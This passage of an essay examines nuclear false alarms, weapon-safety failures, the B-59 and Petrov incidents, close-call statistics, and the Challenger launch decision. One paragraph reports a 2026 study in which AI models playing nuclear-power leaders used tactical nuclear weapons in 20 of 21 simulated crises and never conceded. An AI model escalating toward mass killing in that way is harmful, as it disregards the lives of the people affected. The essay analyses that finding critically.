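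A military unit facing this dilemma has reasons to lean toward "always". Its job is to be ready, and it will have to answer for a weapon that fails to go off when ordered. The history of safety devices supports this. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps toward detonation. By Katzenstein's count, three safety mechanisms failed and a fourth, a low-voltage switch, worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts five failures out of six. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety, spent years developing better devices. Sagan recounts in *On the Brink*, his review of Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* for The American Scholar, that senior air force officials often opposed the devices because they feared a loss of readiness.

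A presidential order of 1962 called for secure launch codes, but Katzenstein writes that the code for the Minuteman missile force was eight zeros for almost twenty years. The air force has denied this. If it is true, the men who set the code defeated a safeguard against unauthorized launch so that it would not delay an authorized one.

Autonomy mattered in the purchase of NORAD's computers. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, described it in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In 1970 the air force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made NORAD use the standard computers that other commands used, which were badly suited to processing warnings in real time. NORAD objected to one part of the system but was overruled. Four air force offices controlled the contracts, and only one of them was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times for the program's managers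 to move to Colorado, without success. When a review in 1977 recommended a single contracting manager, the air force division in charge of much of the work rejected the idea and kept running its own projects. By 1981 the system was five years late.

GAO attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and missing software checks rather than to these quarrels. Hart and Goldwater likewise found no evidence that the divided command had contributed to the events of June 1980. The evidence shows only that the struggle over control left NORAD with a worse system than it needed.

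The wish to avoid blame is easiest to see after an accident. In September 1980 a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile's skin. Fuel sprayed into the silo. SAC headquarters overruled the local commander's plan to open the silo and vent the fumes, and sent in two mechanics instead. When one of them, David Livingston, switched on a fan, the fumes exploded and threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Livingston died. The secretary of the air force told reporters that the Titan was "perfectly safe". The air force said that nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan, but his surviving colleague strongly disputed this.

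Officials treated the false alarms similarly. They told *The New York Times* that the November 1979 warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, although Brzezinski had been awake and preparing to call the president. Sagan objects that blaming a tape or a 46-cent chip draws attention away from the organizational design that let one small fault spread so far. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

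Officials were franker inside the government. Brown promised Carter that the department would be "brutally honest internally" while it made repairs with as little publicity as possible. He worried about how the Soviets would see American forces, so he may have wanted secrecy as much for deterrence as to avoid embarrassment. But an organization needs records to learn from its errors, and Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD had kept none of the false messages its own equipment produced, although its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

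### Which faults they repaired

Sagan's claim that the organizations learned little is true of some faults and clearly false of others. The dates below come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, Odom, Hart and Goldwater, and the GAO.

| Fault | Repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air | SAC ended the airborne alert | One day after the Thule crash |
| Test data could reach the live warning screens | A ban on connecting the test computer without warning, then a separate test center costing $16 million | Under two weeks for the ban, under 11 months for the center |
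| Line-check messages looked like attack warnings | A new format, and a display of NORAD's outgoing messages | About four months |
| Several offices controlled NORAD's contracts | NORAD took over all of them | More than two years after the 1977 review |
| Standard computers unsuited to missile warning | A complete replacement | Imposed in 1970; in 1981 NORAD expected to replace them by 1988 |

In 1985 GAO reported that the false events had not stopped. The replacement was also late, and GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of the five modernization programs was in operation after almost eight years of development.

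The faults that got quick repairs had caused a scare that outsiders knew about, and nobody had to give up much to fix them. After the November alarm, the test center got approvals in less than two months that would normally have taken 12 to 18. The slow repairs required some office to give up control or money. Technical difficulty must also account for a good part of the delay, since replacing a whole computer system is much harder than changing the format of a message. But it doesn't explain the two years it took to put one command in charge of the contracts, a change that needed no new technology.

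The quick repairs were also narrow. In November 1979 Brown told Carter that the ban on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. He may have been right about that cause, but within seven months a different fault made false missiles appear on the screens. Simulated data had already confused the operators at Moorestown in 1962, so the problem of keeping tests separate from live warnings was 17 years old. Some lessons did carry over; for example, NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980.

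Improvements to the weapons themselves took longer. Sagan credits Sandia engineers such as Bob Peurifoy and Stan Spray, who spent many years persuading the Pentagon to install safer components, including a circuit breaker that keeps a warhead from detonating if it falls or catches fire. Damascus and earlier accidents helped them make their case. The engineers are the best example in this history of people whose concern about a disaster led them to correct its causes. They could do so because safety was their profession and they worked outside the air force.

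### Why nothing worse happened

High reliability theorists can point to an impressive record. Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book, cites a document that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None produced a full nuclear explosion on American soil. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come anywhere near war in June 1980. They argued that trained people had to judge the data at every stage before anyone could act on it. Even Sagan grants that the forces did better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

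Design accounts for part of this. The Thule bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion when their conventional explosives went off, and the satellites and radars gave officers an independent check on NORAD's computers. Discipline accounts for another part. The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 compared their sources and held the conferences their procedures called for, as high reliability theory would recommend. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) argues that individuals have on several occasions prevented nuclear use, often by disobeying protocol, but these officers don't fit that description well.

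Luck is harder to measure, but it clearly played a part. According to Katzenstein, the type of switch that held at Goldsboro failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years. The November alarm was also lucky in its timing, since the Soviets invaded Afghanistan within months. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that relations with the Soviet Union were still fairly calm when the alarm occurred, which made officers skeptical from the start.

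Bracken thinks the safeguards handle single faults in peacetime very well but could fail if several faults coincided during a crisis. He describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on an exercise. One American general reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes. Nobody overreacted to the Moorestown alarm, although it came at the worst moment of the Cold War and the backup radars were out of action. That is evidence against Bracken's view, but the alarm involved only one reported missile.

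Shared values had a less visible effect. An officer who wanted only to survive and keep his job had good reason to check whether an attack was real, because a mistaken launch would have brought Soviet missiles down on his own country. The handling of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms is therefore weak evidence that concern for strangers prevented a war. That concern may still have mattered in ways the records don't show. Some American officers had favored striking the Soviet Union first, and a false alarm would have given them an excuse, but no one is known to have tried to use one that way.

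## Officers who held back in 1962 and 1983

The officers who dismissed the false alarms at NORAD were following procedures, but two Soviet officers are famous for relying on their own judgment. According to a popular story, Vasily Arkhipov stopped a submarine captain from firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov reported that a warning of an American missile attack was false before he could be sure. If shared values have ever prevented a nuclear catastrophe, they most likely did so in these two cases.

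### The accounts of submarine B-59

On October 1, 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the far north of Russia for Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The American navy didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes. It had orders to find the submarines and signal them to surface by dropping practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. The president was uneasy about this. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) quotes his brother Robert's note that the president's "hand went up to his face & he closed his fist" when his advisers discussed the charges.

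By October 27 American ships and aircraft had cornered the submarine B-59 in the Sargasso Sea. The submarine was not designed for warm water. Its batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments and higher in the engine room, and men were fainting from the heat and carbon dioxide. Some American sailors made the signals more frightening than necessary. A lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale* recalled in a 2002 article, hosted by the National Security Archive, that his crew resented using only practice charges and packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the grenades had sunk close to the hull.

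The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, a 25-year-old officer who led a radio-interception team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he says that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and lost his temper after an unusually violent explosion. Savitsky sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to prepare it, shouting that the war might already have started and that "we will die but we will sink them all". He then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was traveling on B-59.

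Other accounts put the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced that night. The National Security Archive (2022) bases this mainly on the account of Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines. Savitsky and Arkhipov had gone up to the conning tower. An American plane shone a searchlight on them and fired its guns nearby, and Savitsky, dazzled, concluded that the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but he couldn't get below because the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

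A third version, which Peace News summarizes from Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, is more alarming. The book draws on the memories of Anatoly Leonenko, who was in charge of the torpedo launchers, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator. In this version, Savitsky gave the order twice, once underwater and again after surfacing. The second time, he did reach the control room and had the torpedo prepared for use against the destroyer *Cony*. The signals officer, coming down after him, got stuck with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still outside, saw the *Cony* flashing an apology for the plane's behavior and shouted down to stop the preparations.

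Arkhipov spoke about the incident in public only once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997. In the text of that talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says that the searchlight blinded everyone on the bridge and that the commander "physically could not give any orders". When Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov did not mention his own part in this or say that anyone had reached for the nuclear torpedo. He did say that if Savitsky had dived on instinct, nobody underwater would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them. He was furious with the newspaper that had broken the story, which he saw as part of a campaign to defame the Soviet armed forces. He therefore had a motive to leave out the worst of it, and his silence is weak evidence against the other accounts.

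### The vote that nobody on board described

In the popular story, the three senior officers on B-59 had to agree before they could fire, and two voted yes and Arkhipov voted no. Krepon (2010) told it this way, though he invited readers to object if they thought the memories were faulty. Orlov doesn't mention a vote in his recollections. He says the captain consulted two colleagues after his anger had passed. There was also hardly time for a vote in the conning tower. The story may come from the firing rules, since Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the Archive's Russian programs, says that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order.

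Even the rules for using the nuclear torpedo are uncertain. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) compares two books based on interviews with the submariners. According to Aleksandr Mozgovoi, a Russian military journalist, the crews could use the torpedo only on a special order from the minister of defense. In the book by Peter Huchthausen, a retired American naval officer, an admiral tells the captains that they may use it if the Americans attack, but the conversation is imagined. Later in the same book, a captain opens written orders that match Mozgovoi's version. If the written orders were in force, Savitsky had no authority to fire, and Arkhipov was upholding protocol when he stopped him.

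The historian Sergey Radchenko is skeptical of the whole episode. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), he says that it rests on "contradictory oral history" and agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky's actions starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) compared nine published accounts and concluded that no one on the scene deserves to be called the man who saved the world. He also denies that good luck explains the outcome.

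Some of the details are doubtful too. Drent doesn't believe that the carrier's Tracker aircraft strafed the submarine's wake, because they had no machine guns and their crews mentioned no firing in their reports. But Sherwin, who served in an American anti-submarine squadron in 1962, has no trouble believing it in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*. In the *Nuclear Folly* version, the aircraft was a different type, a Neptune. In 2002 the other submarine captains, including Ketov, did not believe that Savitsky would have given the order. Ten years later, Ketov told Savranskaya about the blocked stairway.

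Still, Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov were all on board, and all three say that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, which is some way short of firing it. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident, because exhausted men were handling weapons in a submarine that was breaking down.

### Why Savitsky stopped

In the versions set on the conning tower, Arkhipov corrected Savitsky's belief that they were under attack. Savranskaya gives his words as "calm down, look they are signalling, not attacking, let's signal back". Savitsky had wanted to fire because he thought war had already begun, and he changed his mind when he learned that it hadn't. There is no sign that the two men differed in how much they cared about human life.

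Savitsky had some information that could have shown him his mistake earlier. The United States had sent Moscow a description of its signals for ordering submarines to surface, and according to Drent, B-59 had received it before the chase. But practice charges are hard to tell from real ones when they go off next to the hull, and he had been out of touch with Moscow for two days.

Savitsky's outburst also weakens the idea that the wish to stay alive reliably restrains people. In Orlov's account, he expected to die and put the honor of the fleet above his own life and the lives of everyone on board. Courage and loyalty of this kind are values that most navies try hard to instill.

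Perhaps a horror of nuclear war made Arkhipov look twice before he reacted. He never said so, and a man who only wanted to get home would have had the same reason to look. His seniority certainly helped, because a captain would listen to him. Sherwin argues that chance saved the world, because Arkhipov happened to be on that submarine. This slightly overstates the role of chance, since the brigade had spread its staff officers among all four boats and another officer of similar standing might have been there instead, though it is unclear whether he would have stayed calm.

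### The captain who wanted to look willing

A less famous incident took place on B-130, another of the four submarines. As American destroyers dropped their charges, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the one in the nuclear tube. The officer responsible for the nuclear weapon warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did".

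Burr and Blanton, drawing on Huchthausen's book, say that Shumkov gave the order to impress the Communist Party's political officer. The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World* says that he wanted to impress Moscow with his dedication and that the political officer objected. In both accounts, he took a step toward nuclear use to look loyal. That is a parochial interest, and it is easy to see how it could arise in a navy that put a party official aboard each submarine. He said he went no further because the explosion would have destroyed his own boat. He may have had better reasons that he kept to himself, since a captain might also say "we would go up with it" to an audience that would despise squeamishness.

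Huchthausen wrote in a novelistic style, and Drent warns that both books contain tall stories. But Huchthausen was a junior officer on the destroyer *Blandy* when it was hunting B-130. He remembers that the *Blandy*'s sonar operators mistook the submarine's decoys for torpedoes, and that his captain got ready to fire back. When B-130 surfaced, an overeager American sailor pointed a gun at it, and Shumkov prepared to fire torpedoes in response. The American crew did not know that a nuclear weapon was involved, so their scruples about nuclear weapons could not have restrained them.

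### Petrov's reasons

On the night of September 25–26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, a siren went off and his screen displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile. Warnings of four more launches followed. The computer rated the alert as highly reliable. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad.

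Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected, and they would have passed a warning up to the general staff and the political leadership. He could not launch anything himself. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The ground radars could not yet have seen incoming missiles, so for some minutes he had no way of checking, and he later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

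In interviews many years later, Petrov gave several reasons. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be enormous, and it made no sense to him to start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new and, he thought, rushed into service. And he did not want to be responsible for a third world war.

The first two reasons are evidence about whether the attack was real, and they would have mattered just as much to an officer who didn't care how many Americans died. In that respect Petrov resembles the officers at NORAD and SAC who noticed anomalies in their own false alarms. If the same fault had shown 500 missiles, his best argument for a false alarm would have become evidence of a real attack, and he might have reported one even though his conscience was the same.

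His aversion to starting a war matters more because he was so unsure. Suppose the chance of a real attack was one half. If he dismissed a real attack, the Soviet Union would lose a few minutes in which to retaliate, but he could not have saved the people under the missiles anyway. If he reported a false attack as real, he might help to kill hundreds of millions of people who would otherwise have lived. Someone who gives those lives great weight will call the alarm false even when a real attack is much more likely than not. Someone who mainly wants to avoid blame will probably pass on what the screen shows, since no one can fault him for that. Concern for strangers could therefore have decided the matter, which makes this the best single case for the objection.

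The Petrov case concerns one man's values, as he described them to admiring interviewers long after he knew he had been right. Petrov himself did not think ordinary decency was enough. He believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, would have raised the alarm in his place, though they presumably had children too.

Petrov was also not the only safeguard against a nuclear war over a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation, and Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. No one knows how they would have reacted, a few weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner.

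### Thirteen cases without a failure

B-59 and Serpukhov-15 belong to a longer series of close calls. Lewis and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, examined 13 incidents in which they believe states nearly used nuclear weapons through misjudgment or in an escalating conflict.

| Date | Incident | Cause, according to Lewis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Operation Anadyr, the Soviet deployment to Cuba | Miscommunication |
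| October 27, 1962 | British nuclear forces during the Cuban crisis | Conflict escalation |
| October 27, 1962 | American forces on "Black Saturday", the worst day of the crisis | Conflict escalation and miscommunication |
| November 22, 1962 | False warning connected with Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West | Espionage |
| October 1973 | Arab–Israeli war | Conflict escalation |
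| November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack on NORAD's screens | Exercise tape |
| June 3, 1980 | False missile counts from NORAD | Faulty computer chip |
| September 25, 1983 | Serpukhov-15 | Technical error |
| November 7–11, 1983 | Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise | Soviet misperception of the exercise |
| August 18–21, 1991 | Failed coup in the Soviet Union | Loss of command and control |
| January 25, 1995 | Launch of a Black Brant research rocket | Russian mistake about what it was |
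| May–June 1999 | Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan | Conflict escalation |
| December 2001–October 2002 | Kashmir standoff between India and Pakistan | Conflict escalation |

They credit several of the escapes to individuals who broke protocol, but don't find this reassuring. They write that these judgments have favored caution so far, but ask how long that can last and whether it holds for every country with nuclear weapons.

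Thirteen successes in 13 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds that people can be relied on to stop. Suppose the cases were independent and each had the same probability *f* of ending in nuclear use. The chance of getting through all 13 is then (1 − *f*)¹³. That chance is 88 percent if *f* is 1 percent, about 25 percent if *f* is 10 percent, and 5 percent if *f* is about 21 percent. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the record therefore rules out failure rates above roughly one in five, but not lower rates such as one in six.

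The cases are not really independent or alike. Three of them belong to the same crisis in October 1962, and Able Archer came only six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. Confusion over a research rocket has little in common with a ten-month military standoff. Governments may also have kept many more incidents secret, and Lewis and colleagues say that their cases may be only a small part of the total. A hundred independent incidents with no failure would lower the upper limit on the risk of failure to about 3 percent per incident, but the world would have run that risk a hundred times.

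Lewis and colleagues were interested in human judgment, so they left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they thought deliberate hedging by both sides drove the escalation. A list chosen this way will naturally contain many incidents in which somebody's judgment was important, so it cannot show how much of the peace since 1945 was due to individuals. In the two American false alarms on the list, the officers followed their procedures.

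A more basic problem is survivorship bias, since a full nuclear war would leave few historians. If the Cold War were run a thousand times, with 13 incidents each time and a 10 percent chance of failure in each incident, about 250 runs would pass without nuclear use. If the chance were only 1 percent, nearly 880 would. Historians in all of these surviving runs would see 13 stops out of 13, and would credit some of them to an officer like Arkhipov or Petrov. Survivors should therefore expect to see a perfect record at either level of risk.

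Survivorship bias only partly applies here, because some failures would have left people to record them. A nuclear torpedo fired in the Atlantic might not have led to general war, and historians in other countries would have survived a nuclear war over Kargil. The absence of such limited failures is evidence that the safeguards were more likely to work than to fail.

Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has since argued that people are overconfident about how well anyone can manage a nuclear crisis. When a crisis ends well, its managers and historians tend to credit skill, although the outcome may have depended on things nobody controlled. On B-59, a signals officer got stuck with his searchlight and blocked the stairway, and it is hard to see how anyone could have planned that. Voorhees's rejection of luck is still a useful warning against overstating its role, since American commanders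 had taken some trouble to tell the Soviets what their signals meant.

### The nuclear taboo among leaders and players

A more general restraint, which political scientists call the nuclear taboo, may have worked before any officer had to step in. It is a widespread feeling that nuclear weapons are different from other weapons and that using them first is almost unthinkable. If the taboo is real, it is the closest thing to a shared value about nuclear war.

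Kennedy and Khrushchev both seem to have dreaded nuclear war. Kennedy asked his press secretary whether he realized that 200 million people would be killed if the president made a mistake. Khrushchev was appalled when Fidel Castro wrote urging him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. He said that "only a person who has no idea what nuclear war means" could talk like that, or one blinded by revolutionary passion, as he thought Castro was. Radchenko believes that Khrushchev never seriously considered a nuclear strike from Cuba. The incomplete Soviet records suggest that on October 22 the Kremlin explicitly forbade its forces there to use any nuclear weapon.

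Khrushchev also thought that nuclear war would be suicide, so self-interest and humanity both gave him reason to avoid it. Neither had stopped him from sending the missiles and gambling that the Americans wouldn't notice until it was too late. His horror of war also did not give him full control over his forces. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's permission. Castro's letter shows that the taboo has exceptions. He had ordinary human attachments, and when he believed that an invasion was about to destroy his country, he called a nuclear attack legitimate defense.

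The political scientist Reid Pauly examined declassified records of 26 war games that American officials, officers and other experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Scholars usually explain such reluctance by deterrence, practicality, precedent, reputation or ethics, and only ethics requires anyone to care about the victims. Players will also hold back if they think a nuclear strike would be useless against guerrillas or would disgrace the United States in front of its allies.

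Pauly's games overlapped with the creation of SIOP-62. The defense establishment that planned to hit a medium-sized city with several bombs also contained people who would not use even one when they had to choose in a game. Their aversion to nuclear war influenced decisions about whether to start one much more than it influenced the technical work of preparing for one, in which planners chose assurance levels and damage criteria.

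In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. They rarely launched attacks on the scale of a full strategic nuclear war. No model ever chose to give in to its opponent, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

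The human players hesitated at the nuclear threshold and the AI players crossed it almost every time, which appears to fit the objection's prediction, but Pauly's players and Payne's models played different games. The Americans were officials and experts arguing around a table with colleagues who would remember what they had said, and they were playing their own country or its adversaries. The models chose from a prepared ladder of escalating moves in a contest that one side could win, and no one would die whatever they chose. A model may treat such an exercise as a strategy game, as many people do when they play one on a computer at home. A fair comparison would require people to play Payne's scenarios under the same rules.

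The models' behavior also depended heavily on the situation. One model, with the same training in both conditions, was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when a deadline meant that waiting would lose the game. Savitsky, too, had seemed steady until his submarine was running out of air and battery power and he had no news from Moscow.

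## The Challenger launch decision

The people who decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger had years of warnings and an evening to discuss them, whereas Savitsky had only minutes to decide. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, and all seven people on board died, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. Nobody at NASA or its contractors wanted this or stood to gain from it. The victims were colleagues and guests, so ordinary human sympathy had a better chance of protecting them than it had of protecting the distant strangers SIOP-62 would have killed.

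The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) is the fullest account of the decision. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, led the commission, which included the physicist Richard Feynman.

### How the joint worked

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle for the first two minutes. Morton Thiokol built each booster's motor in steel-cased sections at its plant in Utah, and workers at the launch site in Florida stacked the sections. At each joint made there, called a field joint, the rim of one section fitted into a U-shaped groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. Putty protected the rings from the burning fuel. When the motor ignited, hot gas was meant to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the first ring, the primary, into the gap. If the primary failed, the secondary was supposed to seal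 the joint.

In 1977 engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The designers had expected pressure to tighten the joint, but it opened by up to 0.052 inch. An O-ring would therefore have to spring back fast enough to stay in contact with metal moving away from it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, wanted a redesign. In 1979 he drafted a memo calling Thiokol's defense of the joint "completely unacceptable". Thiokol thought the joint opened less than Ray thought, and the two sides still hadn't agreed on the measurement when Challenger flew.

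Cold makes an O-ring's rubber slower to spring back. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. In a real motor, Thiokol expected the secondary ring to seal only if it was needed within 0.17 seconds of ignition. After 0.33 seconds, the ring had only a slight chance of sealing.

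In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the secondary ring as a dependable backup and listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. The shuttle's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters signed a waiver the following March. Several managers at Marshall still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

### Four years of damaged seals

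Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but it first burned one on the second shuttle flight. The Rogers Commission traced the damage flight by flight and found that it later got worse.

| Flight | Damage | Explanation at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Holes in the putty | Fly; the next top-level review did not hear of it |
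| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Erosion could reach 0.090 inch at most, and a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed in a test | Fly, accepting some erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985, at 53°F | Soot got past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring | Cold had made this more likely | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; the secondary eroded too | The leak check had missed a faulty ring | A formal "launch constraint", which Marshall then waived for every flight |

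The leak check caused some of the damage to the rings. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to make sure they sealed. Putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure until the air blew through the putty. The air left holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be certain each ring could seal.

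By now some engineers were frightened. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, warned the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure in a field joint could lead to "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a memo about it with "HELP!" and complained that other departments were delaying the work. But in August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had shown headquarters a full list of the damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

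In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the O-ring problem, although the repair was a long way off. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, testified that he rejected the request, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed by mistake, five days before the launch.

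### The night of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature in Florida would fall to around 20°F overnight. Ebeling called his colleagues together, and Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, arranged a conference call with NASA. The main part of the call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida.

Boisjoly described the January 1985 flight, the coldest until then, on which black soot had got past a primary O-ring. He said that launching at a much lower temperature would be like trying to push a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. NASA asked him to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier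 flight.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by this reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data didn't change the existing case for flying. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, asked for five minutes off the line. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that NASA had found the recommendation unacceptable and directed Thiokol to reassess the data. Mulloy denied giving that direction.

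The break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room in Utah, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men gave up when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary failed.

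Lund later explained his change of mind by saying that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its motors were ready to fly. That night the company was trying to prove that they weren't, and he said it could not do so "absolutely". Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the six field joints held even on the day of the accident, so a prediction that all the seals would fail would have been wrong.

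At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked for other comments, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the break, so the people at NASA hadn't heard the engineers continue to object. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing for a delay because of the cold, the ice on the launch pad and the rough sea where ships were to recover the boosters. He said he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle program, and told him about the ships but not about the O-rings. The launch director didn't know about the O-ring concerns either, and he later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had.

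The joint was at about 31°F at liftoff. Hot gas destroyed the seals between the two lowest sections of the right-hand motor.

### The flights they left off the graph

Data that might have settled the argument already existed. The participants looked at the seven earlier flights with damaged field joints, launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and saw no clear pattern. They left out the undamaged flights because they thought these were uninformative. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analyzed this error in a 1989 paper. *'Challenger'*, a teaching handout by Cherry from the University of Waterloo, reprints their introduction with graphs of the data with and without the undamaged flights.

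Damage at 75°F means little unless one also knows how many flights at similar temperatures came back intact. With all the flights included, damage was clearly more common at lower temperatures. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the four coldest flights all had damage. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, and seven of those 23 had damage. There are 8,855 ways to pick four flights out of 23, but only 35 ways to pick four out of the seven damaged ones. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be damaged would be about 1 in 250. This overstates the evidence a little, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after looking at the data. The stronger leak check could also have caused the damage, since all four cold flights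 came after NASA introduced it for the field joints. But of the 15 flights with the stronger check, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the 11 warmer ones did, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times.

Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with another quantity, in this case temperature. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure is uncertain because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

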